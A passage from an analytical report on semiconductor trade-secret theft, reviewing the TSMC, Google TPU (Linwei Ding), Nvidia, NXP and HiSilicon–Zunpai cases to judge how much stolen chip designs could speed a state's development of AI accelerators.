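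The law may not cover the earliest events in the CSMAC case. Its core-technology offences took effect on 5 December 2023, about seven months after the alleged planning began, and criminal laws normally don't apply retroactively. When Chen Chih-chien copied the documents could therefore affect which charges the court can uphold.

Taiwan's lawmakers were mainly concerned about China, but TSMC's two big disputes of 2025 involved a Japanese supplier and an American competitor. In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president who had moved to Intel, because it suspected he would pass on its secrets. Intel has said it sees no merit in the allegations, and no court has found that Lo disclosed anything. 章 points out that taking TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets to Intel could even be economic espionage, because the US government owns about 10% of Intel.

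A customer's accelerator layout would not fit Item 19 well, since the item covers manufacturing methods, not the contents of a particular chip. The layout would still be a trade secret, and stealing it for use abroad would be a crime. But prosecutors might have to rely on the less serious offence unless they could show the layout also revealed protected manufacturing technology.

### What access monitoring caught

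TSMC reportedly limits files to employees who need them and records who opens each one, when, where and on what device. Software alerts security staff to unusual patterns. The company has not explained exactly how it uncovered the 2-nanometre leak, but prosecutors said its monitoring had detected abnormal access to confidential files.

The alarm led to a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025, almost two years after Chen Li-ming first photographed a file. TSMC may have noticed something earlier and spent time gathering evidence. Even so, he had already collected material several times.

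Chen Wei-chieh's copying seems to have gone unnoticed for more than a year. From May 2024 to June 2025, he used an unwitting colleague's account to enter a database he had no right to use. Prosecutors learned of the copied files when they searched Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage during the original investigation, and Chen Li-ming then identified him. 智慧財產及商業法院's *刑事裁定 114年度刑國營訴字第1號* (2026), a detention order in the case, lists TSMC's account and monitoring records among the evidence against him.

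In the CSMAC case, monitoring apparently detected the copying but not its purpose. Investigators discovered the alleged plan with Ding only because they were already looking into him as a suspected spy. An access record can show that an employee opened a file he did not need, but not whether he wanted to impress his manager, start a company or help a foreign state.

Monitoring is therefore more useful as a warning than as a barrier. A state needs to obtain an accelerator's layout only once, and an owner who finds out a year later cannot get the secret back. But other members of a chip agreement could learn from the discovery that the state was preparing for breakout, perhaps well before it had made any chips. Investigators might also learn which people and companies to watch.

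### A foundry's store of other companies' designs

TSMC holds process design kits and masks as well as its customers' layouts. So why do the known cases contain only manufacturing secrets?

The thieves probably took process data rather than chip layouts because the people who wanted the information had no use for a layout. Tokyo Electron sells machines, and an etching engineer learns little from the wiring of an Nvidia chip. SMIC was a young foundry that needed working processes to attract customers, who would bring their own designs. CSMAC was supposed to analyse materials. The thieves also took what they could get through their jobs or contacts, which in these cases was process data.

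Other prosecutions over TSMC's secrets show the same pattern. 智慧財產及商業法院's *刑事裁定 114年度刑營秘聲字第2號*, an order in a separate case, describes the materials and thickness of a protective layer, the make-up of cleaning solutions and quality figures for TSMC's factories, none of which are customers' designs.

TSMC probably guards customers' layouts more closely than most process files, because it could lose a customer over a leak. This is a guess, since TSMC has not published its rules. Courts and prosecutors describe stolen files only in general terms, so the documents in one of these cases could include a layout without the public knowing. A theft that TSMC never noticed would not appear in any of these cases.

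Someone who stole from this store would get different material than an insider at a design company could take. The table shows what each kind of company usually holds.

| Information | Design company | Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, RTL and verification tests | yes | little or none |
| Compilers and other software | yes | no |
| Finished layouts | its own chips | chips of many customers |
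| Layouts of licensed IP blocks | sometimes only an outline | usually complete |
| Process design kit | yes, for each process it uses | yes, with the measurements behind it |
| Final mask data and masks | usually not | yes |
| Process recipe and detailed yield data | little | yes |

A company that licenses an IP block, such as a memory interface or a library of basic cells, may receive only its outline and connection points. In that case, the foundry inserts the full drawing just before making the masks, so even the chip's designers never have the whole layout. A layout stolen from them would be missing the circuits that are hardest to replace.

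An insider at a foundry might also be able to choose which customer's designs to steal. A state with an older factory could look for an accelerator designed for a comparable process instead of the newest one. Nvidia's A100, for example, came out in 2020 on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, and SMIC can now make 7-nanometre-class chips. The state would still have to adapt the layout to its own process, but it would not be starting from a much denser design.

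The foundry's files are most useful to a state that can reproduce the foundry's process. Other states would often do better with the design company's RTL, tests and software.

Layouts have been stolen from design companies. A Taiwanese appeal court convicted Yeh Yu-min, a former technical vice president of a small chip company, of leaking the layout of a chip whose development he had led (智慧財產及商業法院, *刑事判決 112年度刑智上重訴字第8號*). The layout had already passed verification, so whoever received it avoided some of the risk of a new design. The court sentenced him to six months in prison, which he could replace with a fine, and confiscated the NT$700,000 he had made from the leak.

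## Accelerator and processor files taken from Google, Nvidia and NXP

The theft at Google came closest to what a state in breakout would need. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied internal documents about the company's AI accelerators in 2022 and 2023, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets. He had detailed descriptions of the chips and of the supercomputers Google builds from them, but probably not their RTL or layout. Hackers also stole data from Nvidia in 2022, and hackers spent more than two years in the network of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, but much less is public about what was taken from these two companies. Nobody has publicly identified a chip copied from any of these files.

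### What Ding copied

Google designs its own accelerators, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and buys GPUs from another company. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped the GPUs run efficiently. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

Published counts of the files vary because they measure different things. Prosecutors said the former Google engineer uploaded 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They treated only 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer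 Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, which probably refers to those 105 documents.

Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories.

| Category | Contents | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | instruction sets, protocols, internal specifications and "implementation level details" for the TPU's main parts | chip design |
| 2 | design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | chip and system design |
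| 3 | software that manages TPUs and divides work among them | software design |
| 4 | Google's custom machines and systems for GPUs | system design |
| 5 | software that manages GPUs and lets them communicate | software design |
| 6 | specifications for a chip component on Google's network card | chip design |
| 7 | networking software for the same card | software design |

The TPU documents covered the chip's four main parts: the core that does most of the processing, a second core for sparse computation (in which most of the numbers are zero), the interface to high-bandwidth memory, and the links through which TPUs exchange data. To write a compiler for a chip, engineers need its instruction set, which is the list of operations it can carry out. The GPU documents would not help anyone copy a GPU, because they describe what Google built around chips it had bought.

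Neither the indictment nor the published accounts of the trial mention RTL, a netlist, a layout or verification tests. The phrase "implementation level details" could cover anything from block diagrams to fragments of code. But if Ding had taken a complete chip design, prosecutors would have had good reason to tell the jury, since its value is easy to explain. His copies were also PDFs. A PDF can contain printed RTL, but a factory can't make masks from one, and 14,000 pages could not hold the layout of a chip with billions of transistors.

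Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could read many of the documents, Bloomberg Government reported. Prosecutors said that Google limited the trade secrets to people whose work involved them. Both could be right about different documents, but a company is unlikely to let that many people read the RTL of its main accelerator. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) refers to stolen "chip blueprints", which sounds like layouts but is probably a loose description of the specifications.

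So Ding almost certainly had no layout and probably had no complete RTL. A copier with his files would know a lot about how a TPU works but would still have to do nearly all of the detailed design.

Prosecutors told the jury that the documents allowed Ding to "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. The claim is more plausible for a supercomputer than for the chip alone. A state with an older factory would have slower accelerators, so it would need more of them to train a large model. Google's methods for connecting thousands of chips and dividing work among them do not depend on how the chips were made, so the state could apply many of these methods to its own accelerator. The system and software documents might therefore be more useful in a breakout than the documents about the TPU itself.

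### What his company had built

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, Ding received emails about a job at Rongshu, a young Chinese company that was developing software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. Its chief executive had offered to make him chief technology officer. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and helped Rongshu look for investors there. By the end of May 2023 he had founded and was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology.

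Zhisuan proposed to make software rather than a chip. Its planned product was a cluster management system, which assigns work to the chips in a data centre. Zhisuan wrote in a company document that its team had experience with Google's platform of ten thousand accelerator cards and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, accepted the company, and in November 2023 a MiraclePlus affiliate invested in it in return for 7% of the shares.

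According to the U.S. Department of Justice, evidence at the trial showed that Ding intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government develop an AI supercomputer and to collaborate with them on custom machine-learning chips. No published account describes any design work on such a chip.

The company apparently never had a product. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, found that Ding never used the documents to build one and seemed incapable of getting the company running. Ding's lawyers cited these findings when they asked for a light sentence, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

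Zhisuan also had very little time. In early December 2023 Google noticed new uploads and questioned Ding, who signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He said nothing about the files he had uploaded earlier, and that month he downloaded them to his own computer. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It then searched its logs and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, one day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

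That was only about seven months after he had applied to MiraclePlus, so Ding's failure is weak evidence of what an experienced team with state funding could have done with the same documents.

It is also unclear whether anyone else saw the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded them, according to The Wire China, and his lawyer told the jury that he had never used them, transferred them or tried to sell them. But Ding spent about five months in China during the year he was uploading files. He could have described their contents to colleagues or shown them on a screen, and investigators might never have found out. Court filings do not state whether anyone abroad still has the information, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups*.

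### The espionage counts

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. A new indictment in February 2025 had seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each per category of documents. Ding asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Chhabria refused, ruling that the law does not require sponsorship, as Courthouse News reported. But he wrote in June 2025 that the claim that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

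The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. On 29 June Chhabria denied his request for an acquittal or a new trial, but left the question of benefit to the Chinese government for later. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven counts of economic espionage and let the seven theft convictions stand.

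The main problem was that the thefts prosecutors described to the jury ended in April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state entities came from September 2023 or later. Chhabria thought it a "real stretch" to infer what Ding had intended in the spring from what he did in the autumn. Prosecutors answered that the download to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime, and by then he was certainly seeking state customers. Chhabria replied that the theft was already complete by April, and that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

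The judge considered even the later evidence weak. Nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Adams and Brown (2026) argue in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can also make it harder to prove that he meant to help a foreign government.

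The acquittal concerned Ding's intent, not the value of the documents. An engineer who steals files to get rich might not be guilty of economic espionage under Chhabria's reasoning. But if a government later buys the files or hires him, it would have the same information as if it had sent a spy.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, reported as $2,500 in Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) and as $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. Google's loss is a poor guide to what a copier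 could gain, since Google still had its documents and nobody had yet used them to compete with it.

On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, and three related investment partnerships. Rongshu was not among them. The department acted under a law aimed at foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) shows that the entry for one MiraclePlus fund blocks its property and prohibits all transactions with it except the import of goods.

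The sanctions are a government decision, not a court's finding that MiraclePlus took part in the theft. The department sanctioned MiraclePlus on the grounds that it gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake after Ding had advertised his experience with Google's internal technology, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). This does not show that the investors knew he had taken any documents. Beijing strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

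### Nvidia, 2022

Nvidia never had to describe its stolen files in court in the same detail. The company learned of an intrusion on 23 February 2022. About a week later it confirmed that the intruders had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information, and had begun publishing what they took.

The hackers, a gang called Lapsus$, claimed they had been in Nvidia's systems for about a week and had taken roughly a terabyte of data. They threatened to release the chip files for Nvidia's recent GPUs unless the company made its graphics drivers open source, and they mentioned Verilog, a language engineers use to write RTL. They also wanted Nvidia to remove a restriction that slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards.

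Some of the stolen data was clearly genuine. The gang published source code for DLSS, Nvidia's software for improving the graphics in games, along with login details for tens of thousands of accounts. But nobody has publicly confirmed finding a complete chip design in the published files, and Nvidia has not said whether the gang took one.

If the gang did have the RTL of a recent GPU, its theft would matter far more for breakout than Ding's. A state could adapt the RTL to its own factory, although it would still lack any memory interfaces and other blocks that exist only as layouts. There are reasons to doubt the claim, because extortionists benefit from exaggerating, and a gang that really had the files could have published a convincing sample when Nvidia did not give in. However, it could instead have sold the files privately to a buyer with every reason to keep quiet.

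In August 2023 a London jury convicted a 17-year-old over the gang's attacks. It also found that Arion Kurtaj, who was 18, had carried out the acts prosecutors described. Kurtaj was unfit to stand trial, so this finding was not a criminal conviction. The gang seems to have wanted money and attention, and nothing suggests that a state directed it. But anyone could download what it published, including engineers who would not have risked breaking into Nvidia themselves.

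### NXP and the Chimera campaign

NXP makes chips for cars, contactless payments and identity documents. It does not make large AI accelerators, but its case shows how long intruders can stay inside a company that designs processors. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in November 2023 that hackers looking for chip designs had access to NXP's network from late 2017 until early 2020.

NXP said it had suffered no material damage. According to Tom's Hardware's account of NRC's report, the company considered the stolen data too complex for anyone to replicate its designs easily. NXP therefore does not seem to dispute that intellectual property was stolen, but it had an interest in reassuring its customers and shareholders, and it has not published a list of the files.

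NRC linked the intrusion to Chimera, a hacking group that security researchers associate with China. In 2020, the Taiwanese security company CyCraft described the group's campaign against Taiwan's chip industry. It found that the hackers attacked at least seven companies in 2018 and 2019, looking for chip designs, source code, software development kits and other documents. CyCraft did not name the companies or identify any chip whose full design the hackers obtained. No court has tested the group's link to China.

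The security companies NCC Group and Fox-IT reported in 2021 that Chimera had remained in some networks for up to three years. They also found it had collected airline passenger data, which is useful for tracking people but not for making chips.

An intruder who stays for two or three years can take much better files than one who gets in for a week, because they could follow a project through tape-out, wait until the engineers had fixed the faults in the first chips, and then take the corrected files. There is no public evidence that Chimera did this at NXP or anywhere else.

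The hackers may have wanted NXP's designs for something other than copying. Some of NXP's products protect bank cards and identity documents, and an intelligence service could search their designs for weaknesses. A theft for that purpose would not lead to a copied chip, even if it succeeded.

### Other processor cases

A few other recent prosecutions concern chip-design information, but none is known to involve a complete accelerator. In Arizona, an Israeli citizen pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal sensitive semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so the plea alone does not establish that anyone obtained a usable design.

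In February 2026 American prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. Some of the material concerned processor security and cryptography, and prosecutors alleged that some of it went to Iran. Even if the allegations are true, the files would not give Iran a chip to manufacture, because security features are only a small part of a processor.

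An older case involved someone much closer to chip design than Ding was. Peter Kisang Kim had worked for more than twenty years at Broadcom, an American chip company whose products include networking chips for data centres, and was a principal design engineer there. He pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets and received eight months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A state looking for help with a stolen accelerator design would probably get more from someone like Kim than from a software engineer, because he could find and fix mistakes in the RTL.

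### Why no copied accelerators have appeared

The simplest explanation for the lack of copies is that nobody is known to have stolen a complete accelerator design. Ding had specifications, the gang's claim about Nvidia's RTL is unconfirmed, and NXP does not make this kind of chip.

Someone may still have obtained more than the public knows and found the files of little use. NXP's view that its data was hard to reuse is plausible, because a copier must redo much of a design for another factory. China also has capable chip designers, who may find it quicker to build something they understand than to decipher another company's work without being able to ask questions. But stolen designs can sometimes be useful. Prosecutors in China established that a company called Zunpai had used HiSilicon's Wi-Fi chip designs to develop its own products.

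The alternative is that somebody used the files successfully and kept it secret. How easily outsiders would notice depends mostly on what the thief had:

- A copied layout is fairly easy to recognise. A competitor can buy the chip, photograph its layers and compare them with its own.
- Copied RTL is harder to spot, because another factory's version would have different cells and wiring. The chip might still give itself away by reproducing odd behaviour or errors from the original.
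- Copied specifications may leave no trace at all. An engineer who reads that Google tried an approach and abandoned it can simply avoid the same mistake.

The lack of known copies is therefore reasonable evidence that nobody is openly selling chips with a stolen Nvidia layout. It is weak evidence that nobody is using stolen RTL, and almost no evidence that nobody is using documents like Ding's. It is also weak evidence about chips that never go on sale, because a military laboratory could run a few thousand copied processors in its own data centre and the original designer might never get hold of one.

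Copying an accelerator has also been unattractive for reasons that would matter less in a breakout. For years Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips, which came with working software. A company trying to make a copied Nvidia GPU on an advanced process would have struggled to find a factory, since TSMC was unlikely to make counterfeits of its own customer's products. Any company that sold copies abroad would have faced lawsuits. A state that had left a chip agreement would probably have already lost access to foreign chips and foundries, and would care much less about being sued.

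A complete secret copy of a recent accelerator seems unlikely, because it would require a rare theft, a suitable factory and a large team that kept quiet. Partial use of stolen designs is much more likely, especially of whatever Chimera collected, since the group spent years gathering chip designs and someone probably wanted them. An engineer could have used a stolen specification to settle a design question, or copied a block of RTL into a chip that otherwise looks original.

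## HiSilicon's Wi-Fi chips and Zunpai

In July 2025 a Shanghai court convicted 14 people of infringing the Wi-Fi chip trade secrets of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary. They had obtained the information for Zunpai, a start-up run by a former HiSilicon department head. The design secrets passed from one Chinese company to another, so this was not espionage, but the case is unusually clear evidence that people have used stolen design information to develop a chip faster. Zunpai taped out its first chip within about nine months of its founding. Its engineers already knew HiSilicon's work well, though, so it is hard to tell how much of that speed came from the stolen information.

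### The team and the files

Huawei began developing Wi-Fi chips in 2011 and later put HiSilicon in charge. Zhang Kun headed HiSilicon's department for radio-frequency chips, which send and receive the wireless signal. Zhou (2025) reports in *Huawei chip theft case verdict now final* that he left in February 2021 and founded Zunpai in Nanjing the next month. TechRadar's *Ex-Huawei semiconductor secret thieves sentenced to jail* says he left Huawei in 2019. Zhou's date is probably right, because her article follows the prosecutors' account closely. If TechRadar is right, Zhang had much longer to prepare before founding Zunpai.

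Zhang recruited four senior engineers from HiSilicon to run Zunpai's technical departments, and the five of them decided to make a Wi-Fi chip similar to HiSilicon's. Zunpai then hired seven more HiSilicon employees by offering high salaries and better careers. Before and after resigning, the seven took screenshots, copied material and sent it over the messaging app WeChat, sometimes with help from two people who still worked at HiSilicon.

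Prosecutors counted more than 40 items of technical information, valued at 317 million yuan ($44 million). They said Zunpai wanted to shorten development, reach mass production quickly and attract investors sooner, according to China Fund News' *The involved valuation exceeds 300 million yuan! 14 'insiders' sentenced for infringing* (2025).

The prosecutors' public statement does not list the items. Screenshots and WeChat messages are practical for taking specifications, circuit diagrams and pieces of code, but poorly suited to taking a complete layout. Zunpai therefore probably had only some useful design information, whereas Hygon received a full processor design from AMD under licence.

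### How prosecutors matched the technology

Chinese prosecutors examined whether each item was unknown to the public and whether Zunpai's information was the same as HiSilicon's. An official trade-secret guide for chip companies in Shanghai's Pudong district explains how experts usually test both.

To check whether information is public, experts search technical literature, the internet, trade journals and exhibition material. They ask whether it is common knowledge in the industry, whether anyone could see it by looking at a product on sale, and whether a competitor could get it without much effort. Information that the public can lawfully obtain by reverse engineering does not qualify as a secret. If the experts applied this test properly, most of HiSilicon's 40 items were things Zunpai could not easily have learned by taking apart a HiSilicon chip.

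For the second test, experts compare the two sets of information point by point and record which points are identical, substantially identical, similar or different. Prosecutors may insist on this comparison even when the copying looks obvious. Procuratorate Daily (2026) describes a weedkiller case in which a company had used a competitor's documents directly. Prosecutors still asked for a technical comparison because unchanged labels did not prove that the contents were unchanged.

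In the Zunpai case, prosecutors hired senior communications specialists to explain the technology, then worked out which secrets each defendant had taken and what those were worth. Java Architect Essentials' *Shanghai Police Arrest 14 Suspects in Chip Technology Trade Secret Infringement Case*, an anonymous article that deserves some caution, says that 40 technical points in Zunpai's chip were more than 90% similar to HiSilicon's secrets. It identifies HiSilicon's chip as the Hi1152 V100. The experts compared only the points that HiSilicon had claimed as secrets, so even if the figure is right, most of the circuits in Zunpai's chip could be original.

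The valuation is also a poor guide to the time saved. The Pudong guide recommends three methods: development cost if the secret has become public, a reasonable licence fee if the thief has no product on the market yet, and lost sales if the thief does. These methods can give very different values. In the weedkiller case, the owner had spent more than 400 million yuan over eight years, but prosecutors used a licence fee of just over 8 million, about 2% of that.

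No published account includes the method the appraisers used to reach 317 million yuan, which is a large sum for a Wi-Fi chip. Aojie Technology, a Chinese chip company that went public in January 2022, planned to spend about 354 million yuan on an entire commercial project for Wi-Fi 6, the generation of the wireless standard that Zunpai was aiming at. The appraisers evidently thought the 40 items were worth almost as much as it costs to develop a whole chip. That seems high for a selection of documents, unless the documents covered most of the hard parts of the design.

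### The convictions

The defendants contested the case at first, but all eventually pleaded guilty. On 28 July 2025 the Shanghai Third Intermediate People's Court sentenced Zhang to six years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. He is also barred from working in the chip industry for five years, Zhou reports. The four executives he had recruited received three to five years in prison and fines of 1.2 million to 1.5 million yuan. The other nine received suspended sentences and fines of 200,000 to 1 million yuan, so TechRadar's report that all 14 went to jail is wrong. Nobody appealed within the ten days allowed, and the verdict became final.

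The court also ordered Zunpai to destroy all the related technology. Zhou lists a freeze on about 95 million yuan of Zunpai's money alongside this order, but the freeze dates from 2023, when HiSilicon requested it from a different Shanghai court. The freeze was probably meant to secure a future damages claim, and was not a fine.

The court has not published its judgment, so most of what is known comes from prosecutors. Chinese courts acquit very few defendants, and people who plead guilty usually get lighter sentences, so the pleas are weaker evidence than they would be in some other countries. The basic story is still easy to believe, because twelve people from one company started making a similar product and two of their former colleagues could still send them documents.

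### Zunpai's dates

Company announcements and trade reports document much of Zunpai's short history. The table draws on eeNews Analog's *China startup aims at WiFi 6 and 7*, Yao's *Wi-Fi Chip Maker Zunpai Communication Raises Hundreds of Mns of CNY* (2022), Zhou, China Fund News and, for the asset freeze, Java Architect Essentials.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | Zhang founds Zunpai |
| May 2021 | Zunpai raises nearly 100 million yuan |
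| Late 2021 | It tapes out its first chip |
| May 2022 | It announces that it has the first chips back, and that it has raised about 300 million yuan in total |
| 2023 | It completes another funding round |
| July 2023 | A court freezes 95 million yuan of its assets |
| April 2024 | Prosecutors charge the 14 defendants |
| July 2025 | The court convicts them |

Zunpai was developing a chip for Wi-Fi routers with two transmitting and two receiving channels, made on a 28-nanometre process. Seven to nine months from founding to tape-out would be very fast for a complete chip of this kind, but the company's announcement said it had tested a "key component", which might mean only part of the planned chip, such as the radio. Zunpai said the component performed as well as expected or better, but it was announcing a funding round at the time, and no outside test results are available.

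None of these reports mentions a customer or a sale, although Xiaomi, which sells routers, invested in 2022 and would have been an obvious first buyer. Zunpai therefore seems not to have reached mass production by July 2023, 28 months after its founding. A router chip has to work with phones and laptops from many manufacturers, and stolen design documents would have removed only some of the testing this requires.

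### A fairer comparison than HiSilicon

HiSilicon's project was ten years old when Zhang founded Zunpai, and Zunpai had a chip ready for manufacture before the end of that year. The nine-year difference is not a good measure of the time the theft saved, because HiSilicon's decade covered more than the design of one chip. Nobody could have designed a finished Wi-Fi 6 chip in 2011, because the standard did not yet exist. The IEEE, the engineering body that writes it, gave its final approval only in February 2021. HiSilicon must have spent much of the decade on earlier generations and on learning to make Wi-Fi chips. Its ten years also included work on finished products, whereas Zunpai's nine months ended at tape-out, when a design is ready to be manufactured.

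A newcomer in 2021 also had lawful shortcuts that HiSilicon had lacked. CEVA, which licenses chip designs, had offered a complete set of Wi-Fi 6 IP blocks since August 2020, according to Kinghelm's *Lively WiFi 6 chip track* (2021).

Longli Semiconductor would be the ideal comparison because it started in the same month as Zunpai, also aimed at router chips and raised 110 million yuan within five months. However, the trade reports on Longli give no date for its first tape-out.

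Senscomm, a start-up in Suzhou, is the next best. *Chinese Wi-Fi 6 startup raises first funds*, by Clarke, reports that it began in July 2018 with engineers from Qualcomm, Samsung and other companies, and that its core team had worked on about 20 wireless projects. In a Senscomm statement from May 2022, an investor said that the company had taped out and mass-produced its first Wi-Fi 6 chip the previous year. The statement's date comes from Yao (2022), *Fabless Semiconductor Startup Senscomm Raises over CNY 300 Mn from Series A2*.

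| | Senscomm | Zunpai |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | July 2018 | March 2021 |
| First reported tape-out | 2021 | late 2021 |
| Time to that tape-out | 30–41 months | 7–9 months |
| First product | chip for devices such as televisions and cameras | chip for routers |
| Mass production | 2021, according to an investor | none reported |

By these dates, Zunpai was about two to three years faster, but several things probably exaggerate the gap. Senscomm started before the Wi-Fi 6 standard was final. It designed the radio and the baseband (the part that converts data into signals and back) itself, and says most Chinese start-ups license the core Wi-Fi design, which is much quicker. Zunpai may have licensed some blocks. Senscomm's date is also for a chip ready for mass production, and it could have made unannounced test chips earlier. But router chips are generally more complex than chips for a single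 device, so Zunpai's speed would be more impressive if it taped out a complete router chip.

Chinese courts regularly see former employees move this quickly. Zhao (2026), in *Trade Secret Adjudication Trends of the Supreme People's Court IP Tribunal (2025)*, describes a recurring pattern in which whole teams leave a company and release a similar product implausibly soon. One company said it had developed its product in less than six months. Such speed is a good reason to suspect copying, but an experienced team would also be faster than a new one even if it had taken nothing.

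### Files and experience

The engineers alone would have saved Zunpai a lot of time. An industry executive quoted by Kinghelm said the two hardest parts of a Wi-Fi 6 chip were the radio front end and the protocols and algorithms. Zhang had run HiSilicon's radio-chip department, and his colleagues took charge of Zunpai's other technical departments. They would have remembered which designs worked, which failed and roughly how long each stage should take. The Pudong guide warns that many of a chip company's most important secrets are in its engineers' heads.

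Nobody remembers thousands of lines of RTL, the exact dimensions of every part in a tuned amplifier, or years of test results. The best evidence that the files mattered is that Zunpai already had a dozen people from HiSilicon, including a department head, and still asked recruits to bring material and used two insiders to get more. The people involved ran a serious risk of prison, so they probably thought memory was not enough. This isn't conclusive, because copying a file takes seconds and people sometimes take documents they never use.

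It is also unclear when the files arrived. Some of the seven recruits sent material after they had left HiSilicon. Anything Zunpai received after late 2021 came too late to speed up its first tape-out, though it could still have helped with corrections or with the next chip. In the trials over Samsung's DRAM process, a witness could compare CXMT's recipe before and after a specialist joined, but nobody has published a similar comparison for Zunpai's design.

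The gap of two to three years between Senscomm and Zunpai therefore reflects the files, a team that had already worked together on the same kind of chip, a finished standard and perhaps some licensed blocks. The files probably account for well under half of it. A reasonable guess is that they saved several months, or possibly a year if they included working RTL.

Two smaller cases in the Pudong guide involved larger collections of design data. In the first, which reached court in 2009, a design director copied his employer's development database before leaving. His new company used it to design chips and began selling them, although here too the thief was an expert in the design he took.

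The second case involved Guo, a co-founder and chief operating officer of a company that designed AI processors for image recognition. Starting in mid-2022, he copied a large amount of confidential data to the cloud, including core development code. He was also appearing in another technology company's publicity and helping it raise money. In April 2024 a Pudong court gave him a suspended two-year sentence. His company's processors were meant to be embedded in other devices and would have been far smaller than a data-centre accelerator. The guide does not report that anyone made a chip from the code.

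A state that hacked a foreign design company would usually be worse off than Zunpai. It might get more files, but it would not have a dozen of the original engineers to explain them. If it could recruit such a team, the engineers themselves might save it more time than anything they brought with them.

### From a Wi-Fi chip to an accelerator

A Wi-Fi chip typically covers a few tens of square millimetres at most, while Nvidia's A100, an AI accelerator, covers about 826 and has some 54 billion transistors. Forty documents could describe many of the difficult parts of a Wi-Fi chip but only a small part of an accelerator. An accelerator also takes longer to verify and lay out, and needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

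The manufacturing process is also much older than the A100's. Zunpai chose 28 nanometres because it balanced speed, power and cost well and could provide analogue, digital and radio circuits on one chip. SMIC can make 28-nanometre chips, so a Chinese company could have such a chip made in China. The A100 needs a 7-nanometre process, which makes layout harder, masks far more expensive and failed attempts slower to repeat.

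A Wi-Fi chip has much more analogue circuitry for its size than an AI chip. Senscomm (2022) describes a chip that includes the power amplifiers that strengthen outgoing signals and the low-noise amplifiers that pick up faint incoming ones. Their performance depends on the exact shapes of wires and transistors, and engineers may need several test chips to get those shapes right. If Zunpai used the same manufacturing process as HiSilicon, HiSilicon's measurements and tuned circuits could have spared it some of those test chips. On a different process, Zunpai would have had to redo much of the tuning.

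Apart from its fast interfaces, an accelerator is mostly digital, so a thief could move its RTL to another process more easily than a radio design. Stolen RTL might save more months on an accelerator than on a Wi-Fi chip because an accelerator has more digital logic to write and test. But a team could not expect to tape out an accelerator in nine months, as Zunpai did with a much smaller chip.

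## AMD's licensed processor design and Hygon

In 2016 the American processor company AMD lawfully licensed the design secrets of its newest processor to a Chinese partner now called Hygon and helped turn the design into chips. Hygon had a close copy of AMD's processor in production about 29 months after the agreement. A thief with the same files, engineers and factory should take at least that long, because it could not ask the original designers for help.

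### Two companies and one licence

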